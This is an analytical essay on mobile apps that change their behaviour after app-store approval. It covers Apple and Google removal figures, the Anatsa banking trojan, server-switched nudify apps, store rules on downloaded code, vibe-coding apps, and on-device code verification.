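A combination of signs identifies malware better than any single one. In *The Dark Side of Native Code on Android* (2025), Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues compared 97,829 malicious apps with 15,647 popular ones from Google Play, all of which contained machine code. They stress that a suspicious trait does not make an app malicious, but the two groups differed in many ways. Malware more often ran its machine code without any user action, for example when the app started or when the phone was charging. A program trained on all these traits together told the two groups apart with an average error of 2%.

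That would be a great improvement on rejecting every app that loads code. If 1 app in 1,000 is malicious and the program misjudges 2% of malicious apps and 2% of honest ones, then out of 100,000 apps it catches 98 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flags 1,998 honest ones. That's about 20 honest apps flagged for each malicious one, instead of 285, which is often few enough for people to check by hand. However, the program can't assess a file that is still on the developer's server.

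### What one accepted app can't show

The experiments are almost useless for measuring how often the stores' reviews missed such apps. If a store missed fewer than 5% of them, a single attempt would succeed less than one time in 20. One success is therefore compatible with any miss rate from 5% to 100%, by the same standard that gives a limit of 0.1% after 3,000 clean tests.

This range applies only to apps like the ones submitted. Specialists built them to get through review, and most people who submit bad apps are not specialists, so ordinary scams could get through far less often. Publication also skews the evidence, because a team whose app had been rejected would have had much less to write about. Wang and colleagues mention that researchers had discovered only a handful of malicious apps in the whole history of iOS. That could mean that Apple's review worked well or that few people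 had found what it missed.

The two apps that researchers submitted as tests aren't enough to estimate how many other harmful apps reviewers have approved by mistake. A proper measurement would require submitting many test apps of known kinds without the reviewers' knowledge and counting how many passed. Each app would also need safeguards like those the two teams used, since a real user might install it.

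As long as a store admits apps that can load new code after approval, the harm those apps do depends less on the reviewers' skill than on how many developers abuse this ability.

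## How many approved apps change their behaviour afterwards?

Nobody has published a reliable rate. Apple and Google report some of what they catch, and outside researchers describe individual cases. These reports show that many harmful changes happen after approval, but not what share of approved apps they affect.

### Apple's counts

Apple removed over 17,000 apps for bait-and-switch in 2024, according to Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025). It removed nearly 59,000 in 2025, while the number of submissions it rejected for hidden or undocumented features fell by about half.

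| Apple's figures | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | over 7.7 million | over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected for hidden or undocumented features | over 43,000 | over 22,000 |
| Apps removed for bait-and-switch | over 17,000 | nearly 59,000 |
| Apps removed for "fraudulent activity" | over 37,000 | no figure given |

Removals for bait-and-switch grew about 3.5 times, while submissions grew by only 18%. More developers may have cheated, or Apple may have got better at catching them. For example, if 200,000 apps made deceptive changes each year, and Apple caught 8.5% of them in 2024 and 29.5% in 2025, removals would rise from 17,000 to 59,000 with no increase in fraud. Apple also says that investigating one fraudulent app often leads it to several others by the same developer, so finding a few large networks could raise the count considerably.

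Or Apple may have changed what it counts. For 2024 it reported bait-and-switch separately from the 37,000 removals for fraudulent activity. The later figures have no separate line for fraud, and Apple now describes bait-and-switch as changing an app after review "with the intent of financial fraud". If Apple merged the two categories, the comparable total for 2024 would be between 37,000 and 54,000, depending on how much they overlapped. The increase would be between 9% and 59%, instead of 247%. Apple hasn't said it merged them, but the missing line is a good reason not to treat the two figures as a trend.

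The fall in rejections for hidden features is just as hard to interpret. Fewer developers may have tried to hide features, or reviewers may have missed more of them. Developers may also have moved the features out of the submitted file and onto their own servers, where nobody examining the file could find them. That would help explain why rejections fell while removals rose, but Apple has published nothing that would test it. Some of these rejections probably involved no deception, because a developer can forget to mention a feature.

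Some removals could be mistakes too. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, has complained that since about the middle of 2026 the review team has been closing developers' accounts for dishonesty with no apparent oversight. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Shoemaker on a developer whose termination letter named no app, date or screenshot. The 2025 count of removals reflects Apple's decisions, which outsiders can't check, though Shoemaker's complaint doesn't show that the count was wrong.

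### Why 0.65% is not an evasion rate

Dividing 59,000 removals by 9.1 million submissions gives about 0.65%, or roughly 1 in 150, but this isn't necessarily the share of submissions that pass review and then change for the worse.

Each update counts as a separate submission, so a greeting-card app updated monthly accounts for 12 submissions a year, but Apple can remove it only once. Dividing the same number of removals by the roughly 2.2 million apps in the store gives 2.7%, four times the rate per submission. That figure isn't right either, because the 2.2 million excludes apps that Apple had already removed.

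The dates don't match either, because an app that Apple removed in 2025 may have passed its first review in 2019, and an app approved in December 2025 had hardly any time to change before the year ended. Calculating a proper rate would require following one group of apps, such as all those approved in January, and counting how many changed deceptively within a year.

Most importantly, the 59,000 includes only the apps that Apple found. The true number is close to 59,000 if Apple found nearly all of them, but 590,000, or more than a quarter of the store, if it found one in ten. The larger number is hard to believe, but the published figures don't rule it out.

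Apple rejected 22,000 submissions for hidden features before approval and removed 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch afterwards, so reviewers might seem to have missed 59,000 of 81,000 cases, or 73%.

A miss rate should include only apps that already contained the forbidden feature when reviewers examined them, including those that nobody has caught yet. If a developer added the feature by changing a web page a month after approval, reviewers had nothing to find, and the app's later removal doesn't show how carefully they looked.

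Apple's figures are consistent with reviewers missing 8% of the apps that contained the feature during review, or 88%. Suppose for simplicity that each of the 22,000 rejections was a different app. If only 2,000 of the 59,000 removed apps had contained the feature during review, and no others remain undiscovered, reviewers missed 2,000 out of 24,000, or 8%. If all 59,000 had contained it and another 100,000 are still in the store, they missed 159,000 out of 181,000, or 88%.

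### Versioning on Google Play

Google Cloud's *August 2023 Threat Horizons Report* (2023), which covers security threats to businesses that use cloud services, describes how Android apps can become malicious through what Google calls versioning. A developer publishes an app that seems legitimate and passes Google's checks. Later, a server outside the store sends the installed app an update that changes its code and makes it malicious.

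Google's example was SharkBot, malware that starts money transfers from infected phones. The versions on Google Play had reduced functions, which made them look less suspicious, and downloaded the full malware after a user installed them. Google acknowledged that loading code this way gets around some of its screening, and advised companies to restrict which apps their staff could install.

The report estimates that harmful apps account for less than 1% of all downloads from Google Play. Greenberg (2023) wrote in Google's announcement of the report, *August 2023 Threat Horizons Report Provides Cloud-Focused Cybersecurity Insights and Recommendations*, that fewer than 1% of apps are harmful. These two shares could be very different. If 1% of apps were harmful but each had a hundredth of the average app's downloads, they would account for only about 0.01% of downloads. A single very popular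 harmful app could instead make the share of downloads larger than the share of apps.

Greenberg calls versioning a common way for harmful apps to get into the store, but neither account gives the share of harmful apps that use it. The 1% is an upper limit and covers all harmful apps, including those harmful from the start, so it can't be used as the rate at which apps change after approval.

### The PDF reader that turned into a banking trojan

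Anatsa is a banking trojan, malware that gets onto a phone disguised as something useful and then targets the owner's bank accounts. Its operators either made their own file-management apps or bought old, abandoned ones, then waited until the apps had a considerable number of users before adding anything malicious (Krebs on Security, 2023). The security company ThreatFabric estimated in 2023 that the operators' apps had been installed more than 30,000 times through Google Play.

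When someone buys an app, they also take over its users and good reviews. The original developer may have been entirely honest, and Google may have checked their identity and approved every version they made.

In 2025 the operators used the same approach in North America with an app called Document Viewer – File Reader, published by a developer account named "Hybrid Cars Simulator, Drift & Racing". The Hacker News' *Anatsa Android Banking Trojan* (2025) cites figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower showing that the app first appeared on Google Play on 7 May. By 29 June it was the fourth most popular free tool.

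The app was legitimate at release and turned malicious about six weeks later, according to ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Targets North America Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process*. The malware, presented to users as a "PDF Update", went out from 24 to 30 June. The Record explains that in such campaigns the update installs Anatsa as a separate app. Counting from the release date given by Sensor Tower, users had a working PDF reader for 48 days before it began a week of delivering malware.

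ThreatFabric put the downloads at over 50,000 and Sensor Tower at around 90,000. These figures may well be consistent, because Google Play shows downloads in broad bands and an app with 90,000 appears as "50,000+". Neither is a count of victims, since some people will have deleted the app before 24 June and others may have declined the update.

The case also shows how much a harm rate can depend on the rule for counting downloads. Everyone who downloaded the app in May received a harmless program. Google could count those downloads as harmless, because they were at the time, or as harmful, because the same installed app later delivered a trojan. If an app gains users for seven weeks and is then used to attack them for one, the rule could determine how most of its downloads are classified.

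### One app, two versions

An investigation by Matt Burgess, published in WIRED in November 2026, describes a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which were presented as everyday services such as language tutors or AI workout coaches. Under certain conditions, the apps instead opened a web page where users could upload someone's photo and generate sexually explicit images and videos of that person. Unlike the PDF reader, they didn't need to change at a particular time or bring new software onto the phone. Software that generates such images without the person's consent is often called a "nudify" app.

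Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, examined the code of the apps and their websites. In the passages that Tsai quotes, Bouchaud explains that each newly downloaded app sent a server information including the user's language and where the user had come from. The server then determined whether the app would show the explicit version. Bouchaud found no clear list of criteria, but arriving through one of the network's advertisements on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger.

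Apple explained the case differently. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers afterwards replaced the website that supplied the apps' content. Both explanations could be true. If the developers only replaced the website, a reviewer who opened the app again a month later would notice. If the server chooses a version for each user, the reviewer could open the app every day and always get the language tutor, while someone who had clicked on the advertisement got the other version. In the notation used earlier, c then depends on x.

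A server-side switch like this doesn't need any new code in the app. The approved file already contains a window that displays web pages, as many legitimate apps do, and the server determines which page it shows. The page may include scripts, but the phone's built-in browser runs them as it would for any website. A search for downloaded code would therefore miss the change, and the modified phone that Qu and colleagues used to capture newly loaded Java code would have captured nothing. The case also doesn't fit Google's 2023 description of versioning, because the app's code on the phone stays the same.

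Apple's own count may not include an app that sells forbidden images to willing customers. For 2025, Apple described bait-and-switch as financial fraud against customers, which such an app does not commit. When Apple tightened its rules in October 2026, it used the term for nudify apps as well, so the 2026 figure may cover more than the 2025 figure did.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that AI Forensics traced 444 app records in the network through the settings of related websites. These apps were not all in the stores at the same time. Google Play still had 27 of them on 11 September 2026, and the App Store had 21. The researchers also identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January that matched the network's pattern.

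Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED asked about them. Apple removed 19 after WIRED sent it the domains involved, so its own monitoring had evidently not been enough. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week, and its customers could pay through Apple's and Google's payment systems.

The 444 records show the size of one network, but not the share of approved apps that behave this way. The researchers started from a suspicious app and followed its connections, which is a good way to find more apps like it but would have missed those from unrelated developers, however common they may be.

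Tsai concludes that App Review cannot defend against bait-and-switch and can only police it afterwards. This is right for an app whose server shows reviewers a harmless page, although review can still stop developers who leave the forbidden feature in the submitted file. Removing an app from the store may not stop people who have already installed it from using it. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that removed nudify apps still worked on its test phones, so a removal count doesn't measure how much use has stopped.

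### How to measure the rate

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 of them (70%) could produce non-consensual fake nudes, as reported in Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. They could calculate this rate because they also counted the apps that refused. But their tests don't show when the apps gained this ability, and many may have had it openly when the store approved them.

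To measure change after approval, a store could re-examine a random sample of all its approved apps and compare each app's behaviour with a record kept from its original review. If 30 out of 3,000 apps had made a harmful change, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.7% to 1.4%. If none had, the rule from the earlier calculation would put the rate below 0.1%.

These figures would be unreliable if the examiners used phones that a server could recognise as belonging to Apple or Google. The examination has to take place on ordinary users' devices, with their consent, or on phones that look the same to a server. Some of these phones should get their apps through advertisements, and some should be used in different countries and languages. The Tech Transparency Project did something similar on a small scale by setting up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. Recording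 activity on users' phones could expose their messages and photos, so the store would have to limit what it collected.

How often the apps are checked also matters. If the PDF reader was in the store from 7 May to 30 June and delivered malware only in the last seven days, a single check on a random day would have had about a 13% chance of falling in that week. With a check every seven days, one would always have fallen in that week. Checks should also continue after the store removes an app, because it may still be running on people's phones.

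The examiners would still miss some harmful changes. The store could estimate how many by secretly including test apps with known changes, much as researchers have done with submissions. If the examiners caught only half of the test apps, the true rate would be about twice the measured one, provided real cases are about as hard to spot.

Two figures would be useful: the share of apps that change harmfully, and the share of users who have such an app when it changes. A thousand such apps with ten users each would make up most of the first figure but add little to the second.

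It takes less work to compare two independent searches. Suppose Apple's monitoring finds 600 deceptive apps in a month, an outside team finds 100 in the same store, and 30 are on both lists. Apple then found 30% of the outside team's apps. If it found the same share of all deceptive apps, there are about 2,000 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because the two searches are likely to miss many of the same apps.

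Re-examining apps at random would be more reliable, and the number of checks need not be a serious obstacle. Checking 3,000 apps once a week for eight weeks would take 24,000 checks, slightly fewer than the number of submissions Apple reviews in a day. But each check on a realistic phone would take longer than an ordinary review.

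## What rules did the marketplaces make, and where do they fall short?

Apple and Google have responded to changes after approval mainly by writing rules about what an installed app may receive. Google's Chrome Web Store has done the same for extensions, which are small programs that add features to the Chrome browser. The rules are meant to separate code, which a reviewer should see first, from content, which a developer may send at any time, but each store defines the boundary differently.

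### Google Play

In April 2013 Google ruled that an app from its store could not modify, replace or update its own program code except through the store's update mechanism. The rule forbade the updates that Facebook had begun sending directly to selected users, and would also forbid a greeting-card app from fetching a new version of itself from its developer's server. It less clearly covered an app that left its own file unchanged and fetched an additional one, like the app with the download button that Poeplau and colleagues submitted the same month.

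Google's current policy on device and network abuse also forbids apps from downloading additional files of executable code, such as compiled Java code or machine code, from anywhere but Google Play. The policy exempts code that runs in an interpreter with only indirect access to Android's own functions, such as JavaScript on a web page that the app displays. Without such an exemption, Google would have to ban every app that can open a website.

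The card app's animation scripts could fall under the same exemption, whether they draw a snowman or copy the address book. Google therefore adds that scripts loaded at runtime must not make violations of its other policies possible. This prohibits the address-book script, but the condition is harder to enforce than the ban on compiled code, which a reviewer can check by searching the submitted file for functions that load such code. To enforce the condition on scripts, the reviewer would have to inspect scripts that may not exist yet or reject every app whose scripts could misuse the contacts, even if they never do.

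Even the simpler ban works only if someone enforces it. Qu and colleagues found 27 apps that were running Java code from a remote server in November 2016, more than three years after Google's first rule.

### Apple's guideline 2.5.2

Apple's main rule, guideline 2.5.2, requires apps to be "self-contained in their bundles" and forbids them to download, install or run code that introduces or changes features. The Apple news site iClarified recorded an older version that banned downloaded code whether or not it changed a feature.

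The licence that developers sign is less strict. It permits downloaded code unless it changes the app's primary purpose by adding features "inconsistent with the intended and advertised purpose", according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*.

Suppose the card app's server sends a script that straightens a snowman's hat. The guideline and the licence probably both allow it, unless a reviewer counts every correction as a change in functionality. Both forbid a script that opens a casino. A script that lets users record a video greeting is harder to judge. The guideline forbids it because it introduces a feature, but the licence seems to allow it because it suits a greeting-card app, so even a developer who reads both documents carefully can't tell whether it is permitted.

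Apple forbids Mac App Store apps to download code or "resources" that add functions or make the app very different from the version it reviewed. Pictures and web pages could count as resources, so the rule could cover changes that involve no new code. Comparing the app with what reviewers saw is also close to what users care about. But applying the rule requires keeping a record of the review and checking the app again later.

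In March 2017 Apple acted against tools such as Rollout and JSPatch, which let developers repair installed apps remotely. The developer's server sent a script, and the tool used it to replace functions inside the running app. The script could also call functions of the phone's operating system, including private ones that Apple doesn't let outside developers use. Apple wrote to developers whose apps contained such code and told them to remove it, even if they weren't using it. It also warned that an attacker could intercept a script and substitute another.

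Apple banned an ability, which is much easier to detect than a misuse because the tool that provides it is in the submitted file. It did not ban React Native, a toolkit whose apps run JavaScript, although those apps can also receive new scripts after approval. A React Native script can normally use only the phone functions that the developer connected to it in the approved file, so a reviewer can list what a later script could do. The risk depends on what the interpreter lets its input do, as with Cohen's mail system, which could only display files.

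### Mini apps and their hosts

Some apps consist largely of other people's software. Apple's guideline 4.7 allows an app to offer mini apps, mini games, streaming games, chatbots and plug-ins that are not in the approved file, but makes the host app's developer responsible for all of them. According to the text that cur.at reproduced in 2024, Apple will reject the host app if software it offers breaks the guidelines.

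The host must also keep an index of the software it offers, and may not give that software access to the phone's native functions without Apple's permission. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that Apple revised its rules on external software in November 2025 and stated explicitly that mini apps written in HTML5 and JavaScript, the languages of web pages, fall under guideline 4.7.

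A host has some advantages over Apple. It runs the interpreter, so it can record what each mini game does and switch off one without removing the others. It also knows its suppliers and has a business to lose. But a game's maker can change the game on a server after the host has checked it, just as the card app's developer can change the app after Apple has reviewed it. If 1 game in 200 turns bad, a host with 2,000 games will have ten bad ones. Apple then has to decide whether those ten justify removing the whole app, including its 1,990 good games.

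Chatbots are harder still for the host. Nobody wrote the offending answer in advance, so there was never a copy to check.

### Chrome extensions

Chrome has the strictest rule on interpreters. Manifest V3, the current extension format, requires all of an extension's code to be in the package its developer submits, and reviewers must be able to work out from that package what the extension does. An extension may fetch data but not logic, and Google specifically forbids developers to build an interpreter for complex commands from a server, even if the commands arrive as data. If the card app were a Chrome extension, the rule would apply to its scripts even if the developer called them "animations".

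The word "complex" is open to interpretation. A file from the server might make the extension show snow. It might list a different effect for every day of the year, or show snow only to users who have sent five cards. With a few more commands, it could make the extension send a card to every contact. That last file is a program, but it is hard to say at what point in this series a file becomes one. A reviewer could reasonably accept the four-command animation format described earlier, since none of its commands reads or sends personal data.

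Google lets extensions fetch a settings file that determines which features are on, provided the code for those features is in the package. Reviewers may then have to read the code to find a dormant feature.

Google also makes an exception for scripts the user chooses to run. For instance, some people install an extension that manages such scripts and use it to hide part of a news site or enlarge its text. The scripts come from outside the package by design. Chrome provides a separate interface for them, which works only after the user turns on a setting.

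This exception stops an extension's developer from sending a new script without the user's knowledge. It doesn't make the script safe, and many people who install scripts can't read them. Apple's exception for teaching apps has a similar weakness. The app must let users view and edit all of the downloaded source code, which protects only those who understand it.

### A game level, a bug fix and a hidden feature

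A few lines of text from a server can add a level to a game, fix a bug or reveal a hidden feature. The rules treat these changes very differently, though all of them change what an approved app does.

Apple lists new game levels among the things developers may sell by subscription, so it expects them to arrive after review. A level that consists only of positions for walls and monsters is content under all the rules. But many games put small scripts in their levels, for example to open a door when the player has found two keys. Chrome's rules forbid such a script in an extension unless it is in the package, while Google Play's allow it if it runs in a suitable interpreter. Under Apple's guideline, the answer depends on whether the door counts as a feature.

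Apple treats even some whole games as content. Its rule for creator apps, in which users make things for other users, allows "casual games" as long as they don't change the app's core features.

The case for allowing scripts is strongest when an app is broken. Suppose the card app sends 2% of its cards to the wrong friend, and people send a million cards a day. If the review of a corrected version takes two days, 40,000 cards will go to the wrong friend in the meantime. A three-line script could fix the problem within an hour. But a developer who can replace the function that picks the recipient can also make it add a stranger as a recipient of every card. Chrome gives up the quick repair to prevent this abuse, as Apple did in 2017, while Google Play accepts more of the risk.

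Developers can often limit the damage from a broken feature by turning it off with a server-side switch until the corrected version arrives. But a switch can also reveal a hidden feature. A ban on downloaded code doesn't cover this, because the code was already in the approved file, so the stores rely on rules about honesty instead. Apple's guideline 2.3.1 banned hidden, dormant and undocumented features, and Google Play has a similar ban.

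| Change after approval | Apple, on the iPhone | Google Play | Chrome extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game level that is only a layout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Game level with a new script | Depends on whether it changes features | Allowed in a suitable interpreter | Forbidden |
| Bug fix sent as a script | Unclear; Apple banned some tools for it in 2017 | Allowed in a suitable interpreter | Forbidden |
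| Setting that reveals a feature reviewers knew about | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Setting that reveals a feature hidden from them | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The app and the server may behave the same way in both of the last two rows. The difference is what the developer told the reviewers, which no scan of the file can show. The nudify apps in WIRED's investigation didn't need a dormant feature in the file, because the feature reached them as a web page.

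### Apps that write apps

All of these rules depend on somebody knowing what the new code or feature will be. In a vibe coding app, neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what program the AI model will write. Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode in March 2026, saying that some of their features broke its long-standing ban on running code that changes how the app itself or other apps work. MacRumors reported that Apple cited guideline 2.5.2 and denied having any rule specifically against vibe coding.

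Apple seems to have objected in particular to how Replit displayed the programs it generated, which usually ran in a web page inside its own app. Replit expected Apple to approve its update if the programs opened in a separate browser instead. Apple's reviewers told Vibecode they would probably approve its update if it stopped generating software specifically for Apple devices.

Anything, another app that turns descriptions into programs, reached the iPhone in November 2025. Its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, says people have used it to publish thousands of apps in the App Store. Apple blocked its updates from December. Amin then submitted a version that showed the generated programs in a web browser, the change that Replit expected would satisfy Apple. Apple rejected that version and removed Anything from the store on 26 March, again citing guideline 2.5.2, according to a report quoted in *Updates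 to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (Tsai, 2026).

Tsai asks why Apple blocked only the updates if the apps had been breaking an old rule all along. In Tsai's view, either Apple should have rejected the apps long ago or it was presenting a new policy as an old one. Tsai also thinks the changes Apple wanted sound like removing the apps' core functionality. Apple reportedly placed no such limits on v0, a similar app from Vercel.

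Much of the disagreement is about whether a generated program changes the app or is just its output. A letter typed in a word processor isn't a new feature of the word processor. By the same reasoning, writing programs on request is what Replit advertises, so a generated program doesn't change the app's primary purpose and the licence should allow it. But guideline 2.5.2 bans code that introduces features "including other apps", and a generated program could reasonably count as another app. Unlike a letter, it can also prompt the user for a password and send it elsewhere.

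This makes the safety argument for Apple's position fairly strong. Someone could open an app that Apple has approved and end up using a program nobody has reviewed. The user may have no programming experience and be unable to notice a fault. If the app gives generated programs access to the phone's functions, a faulty one could misuse permissions that the user granted for another reason.

Moving the program to a browser solves only part of this. The program no longer runs under the approved app's name and loses any special access the app gave it, but it is still unreviewed and can still ask the user for a password. The move clarifies what Apple has approved more than it protects the user.

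The competition argument is that vibe coding apps threaten Apple's commercial interests. They let people build software that never passes through the App Store, which could reduce Apple's revenue, and they compete with Xcode, Apple's own developer tool. Some developers told The Information that Apple has an incentive to steer them towards its own products. Delays also hurt competitors. Replit fell from first to third place among free developer tools after its last update in January, and partly blamed the drop on being unable to release another.

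Apple's condition for Vibecode fits this argument better than its condition for Replit does. Apple reviews a generated iPhone app before it can be sold in the App Store, whereas a generated website needs no approval from Apple. Banning only software for Apple devices therefore seems an odd way to protect users. There could be a safety reason if Vibecode let such software use phone functions that a web page can't reach, but MacRumors reported no such reason. Developers said a surge in new apps was slowing approvals, so Apple may also have wanted fewer submissions.

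These facts don't establish Apple's motive, and Apple could have had more than one. Apple's differing treatment of Anything and v0 is the best evidence against a purely technical explanation, since a consistent technical rule would apply equally to similar apps. That evidence is limited because outsiders don't know exactly how each app ran its programs or what Apple told its developer.

Guideline 4.7 requires the host to keep an index of the software it offers, and these apps can't list programs that their users have not yet thought of. The guideline otherwise seems to fit, because a generated web program resembles a mini app and the host would be responsible for it. The rule for creator apps is a closer fit, because it treats a casual game that a user makes inside the app as content and does not require the app's developer to have seen it first.

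Apple has apparently recognised that the rules need changing. In May 2026 The Information reported that Apple was designing a system to admit apps with AI agents and coding features while keeping its security and privacy standards. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* adds that agents can make mini apps and carry out complex actions on their own, and that Apple wanted to prevent rogue agents from deleting users' content. The report gave no details of how the system would work.

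Neither revision of the guidelines since then appears to contain such a system. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, summarised the June revision as covering alternative distribution and child safety. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists the seven parts of the guidelines that Apple changed in October, and they do not include 2.5.2 or 4.7. Developers of code-generating apps therefore still face the rule that Apple used against them in March.

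### Guideline 2.5.19

One of the October changes was guideline 2.5.19, which Apple announced on 16 October 2026. It bans apps that "misrepresent their purpose during review" and reveal harmful capabilities, such as nudification, only after approval. Apple said it was clarifying an existing ban. It also said that offending apps would face removal from the store, and that their developers would face expulsion from the Apple Developer Program, which they must belong to in order to publish there. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports the same penalties.

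The guideline is more specific than the announcement. Apple tells developers not to include hidden, dormant or undocumented features and to make an app's functions clear to users and reviewers. Apple can remove an app or terminate the developer's account for attempts to conceal undocumented features in the app's file, for instance by obfuscating the code (rewriting it so that it still works but is hard for people to understand).

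*Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the wording of the announcement doesn't quite match that of the guidelines page. The difference could matter for an app whose forbidden feature is on a website. Its developer has misrepresented the app, which the announcement covers, but may not have concealed anything in the app's file. Apple would then have to rely on the guideline's broader ban on hidden features, or on another rule, such as its ban on pornography.

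Apple's sentence about obfuscation gives reviewers something to look for before approval. They will need to apply it carefully, because honest developers also obfuscate code to prevent copying. The sentence covers obfuscation that hides an undocumented feature, so reviewers still have to find the feature or infer that it exists.

### Can bans deter what review misses?

Tsai points out that Apple admits the conduct already broke its guidelines, yet offers stronger guidelines as the solution. The older text supports this criticism. In the spring of 2026, Apple already banned hidden features and threatened to remove the apps of anyone who tried "to trick the review process" and expel them from the developer program. The new guideline also doesn't help reviewers see what a server will send next month.

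A defender of the rule could reply that a penalty can deter deception without better inspection. Tax authorities examine few returns closely, but the threat of a fine still influences people whose returns they never open. Some developers won't attempt the deception if they expect to be caught eventually and lose their accounts.

How well this works depends on what the developer has to lose. Suppose a developer would earn G from cheating before Apple stops it, Apple catches a cheat with probability p, and a ban costs the developer L. Leaving conscience and the law aside, cheating pays if G is greater than p × L. If the card app's developer expects $500,000 in future profits and has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $100,000, so a hidden casino that would earn $50,000 isn't worth it.

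A developer who spends $1,000 on a new account and a simple app, and plans to abandon both, loses only that $1,000 if Apple bans them. Even if Apple is certain to catch them, cheating is profitable if the app earns more than $1,000 before its removal. Bans therefore deter established companies much better than they deter people who publish dozens of disposable apps a week, as the nudify network sometimes did.

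Apple can make disposable accounts more expensive by checking developers' identities, as it already does. It can also catch the apps sooner, which reduces G. Since Apple handles payments inside many apps, it can sometimes withhold the money. This would hurt a network that sells forbidden images through Apple's payment system, but not the operators of a banking trojan, who steal directly from victims' accounts. People who buy an abandoned app can start with the previous owner's good record.

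Apple says it terminated over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse in 2025, a figure Rijo takes from the October announcement. The figure shows that the threat of termination is real, but not how many people it deterred from cheating. It may also count some people more than once, if they returned under new names and were terminated again.

Large developers are in a different position because removing a popular app also inconveniences the store's customers. Apple has privately threatened some of them with removal. In January 2026 it warned Elon Musk's company xAI that it would remove the Grok chatbot's app unless xAI stopped Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter from Apple to US senators reported by MacRumors. A warning lets the developer correct the product before the app is removed, which makes sense if the harmful output comes from an AI model and the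 developer may not have intended it.

Mistaken bans are a serious drawback of this approach. *Developer Accounts Removed* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from developers who say they never learned what they had done wrong. Viktor Seraleev's company received a notice in August 2023 that named a licence clause but not the app concerned. The company suspected that a competitor had bought fake reviews to get it banned. Apple rejected its appeal and called the decision final. Another developer reported that Apple terminated an account that had no apps in the store and was used only to read documentation and download graphics tools.

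These reports come from the developers themselves, and Apple may have had evidence it didn't share. But if even 1% of the 193,000 terminations were wrong, 1,930 developers lost their accounts unfairly.

Wrongful bans also weaken deterrence. If Apple bans 20% of developers who cheat but also 5% of honest ones, cheating raises the risk of a ban by only 15 percentage points. The expected loss from cheating in the earlier example falls from $100,000 to $75,000. If Apple banned 20% of honest developers too, the threat of a ban would deter nobody, because honest developers would be just as likely to be banned.

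Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, says he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't search the text for loopholes. In the passages Tsai quotes, Shoemaker argues that vague guidelines work only if reviewers tell developers what they saw. He also says a separate fraud team, whose job was to examine evidence, used to decide on these terminations. Now, he argues, the people annoyed by a developer's tenth resubmission may also decide whether that developer was dishonest.

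## What can be checked when code is loaded or while it runs?

New code has to reach a phone before it can run there, so the phone can examine a file that the store's reviewers never received. The phone can therefore sometimes act before a user's address book is copied, whereas banning the developer afterwards doesn't help that user.

### A list of approved code

Poeplau and colleagues built such a check into Android 4.3. An app could run a new Java file only by loading it through Dalvik, the part of Android that ran Java code at the time. The team changed Dalvik to compute each file's hash before loading it, and to block the file if the hash wasn't on a list of approved hashes stored on the phone.

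Verification services would examine code and publish signed lists of what they had approved. Google, an employer or a security company could run such a service. Users would choose which services to trust, and approval from any one of those would be enough. The maker of an advertising library could submit each new version once, without waiting for thousands of app developers to send out updates.

When someone installed an app from outside the store, Android 4.2 already sent the app's hash to Google to be checked against known malware rather than approved code. New malware passes this kind of check until somebody identifies it, and a phone without a connection allowed the installation unchecked. A list of approved code blocks new malware from its first day, but it also blocks harmless code that nobody has examined yet.

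The team tested their version with an app that tried all five ways of running additional code. Dalvik blocked the Java files, the machine code and the code from other installed apps. Running a separate program now required a new permission, which the test app didn't have. The phone still installed another app but didn't start it. The modified system also stopped two attacks the team had developed against software used in real apps.

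The check itself was fast. Hashing a 20-megabyte file took 123 milliseconds, and finding a hash among a million took 0.25 milliseconds. These times come from an emulator on an Intel Core i7, and a phone of that period would have been slower. The phone needs to hash each file only once. A million 32-byte hashes take up about 30.5 megabytes of memory, which all the apps share.

The larger drawback is that somebody has to examine every file, which in effect brings back review before release, one file at a time. Machine code is especially awkward because, once it is running, it can load or assemble further instructions without going through Dalvik. The phone checks a machine-code file when an app loads it, but the verification service has to establish beforehand that the file won't load anything else. Developers might have to show the service their source code.

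It also has the same weakness with interpreters, because the card app's animation scripts count as data and Dalvik would never check them. Poeplau and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the approved app has to contain every function the scripts can use. A verification service might flag unused code for reading contacts in a simple game, but it would have less reason to flag contact-reading code in a greeting-card app, which needs it.

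### Protecting files from tampering

Developers could get some of this protection without waiting for Google to change Android. *Grab 'n Run* (2015) presents a free library that verifies code before an app loads it, and a tool that automatically converts most existing code to use the library. It reports fewer vulnerabilities in a user study and a negligible slowdown. The library could have protected the game whose advertising library accepted updates from anyone. It doesn't stop developers who plan to send malware, because they won't use it.

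Google has since built narrower checks into Android. They apply only to apps that target a particular version, meaning the developer has declared them ready for that version's rules. Google's *Behavior changes* for Android 10 describes a ban on directly running program files from an app's home directory, where the app can write. For apps that target Android 14, the system refuses to load a Java file at runtime unless it is read-only, according to Google. Android 17 extends this rule to machine-code libraries, according to Google's *Behavior changes* for that version.

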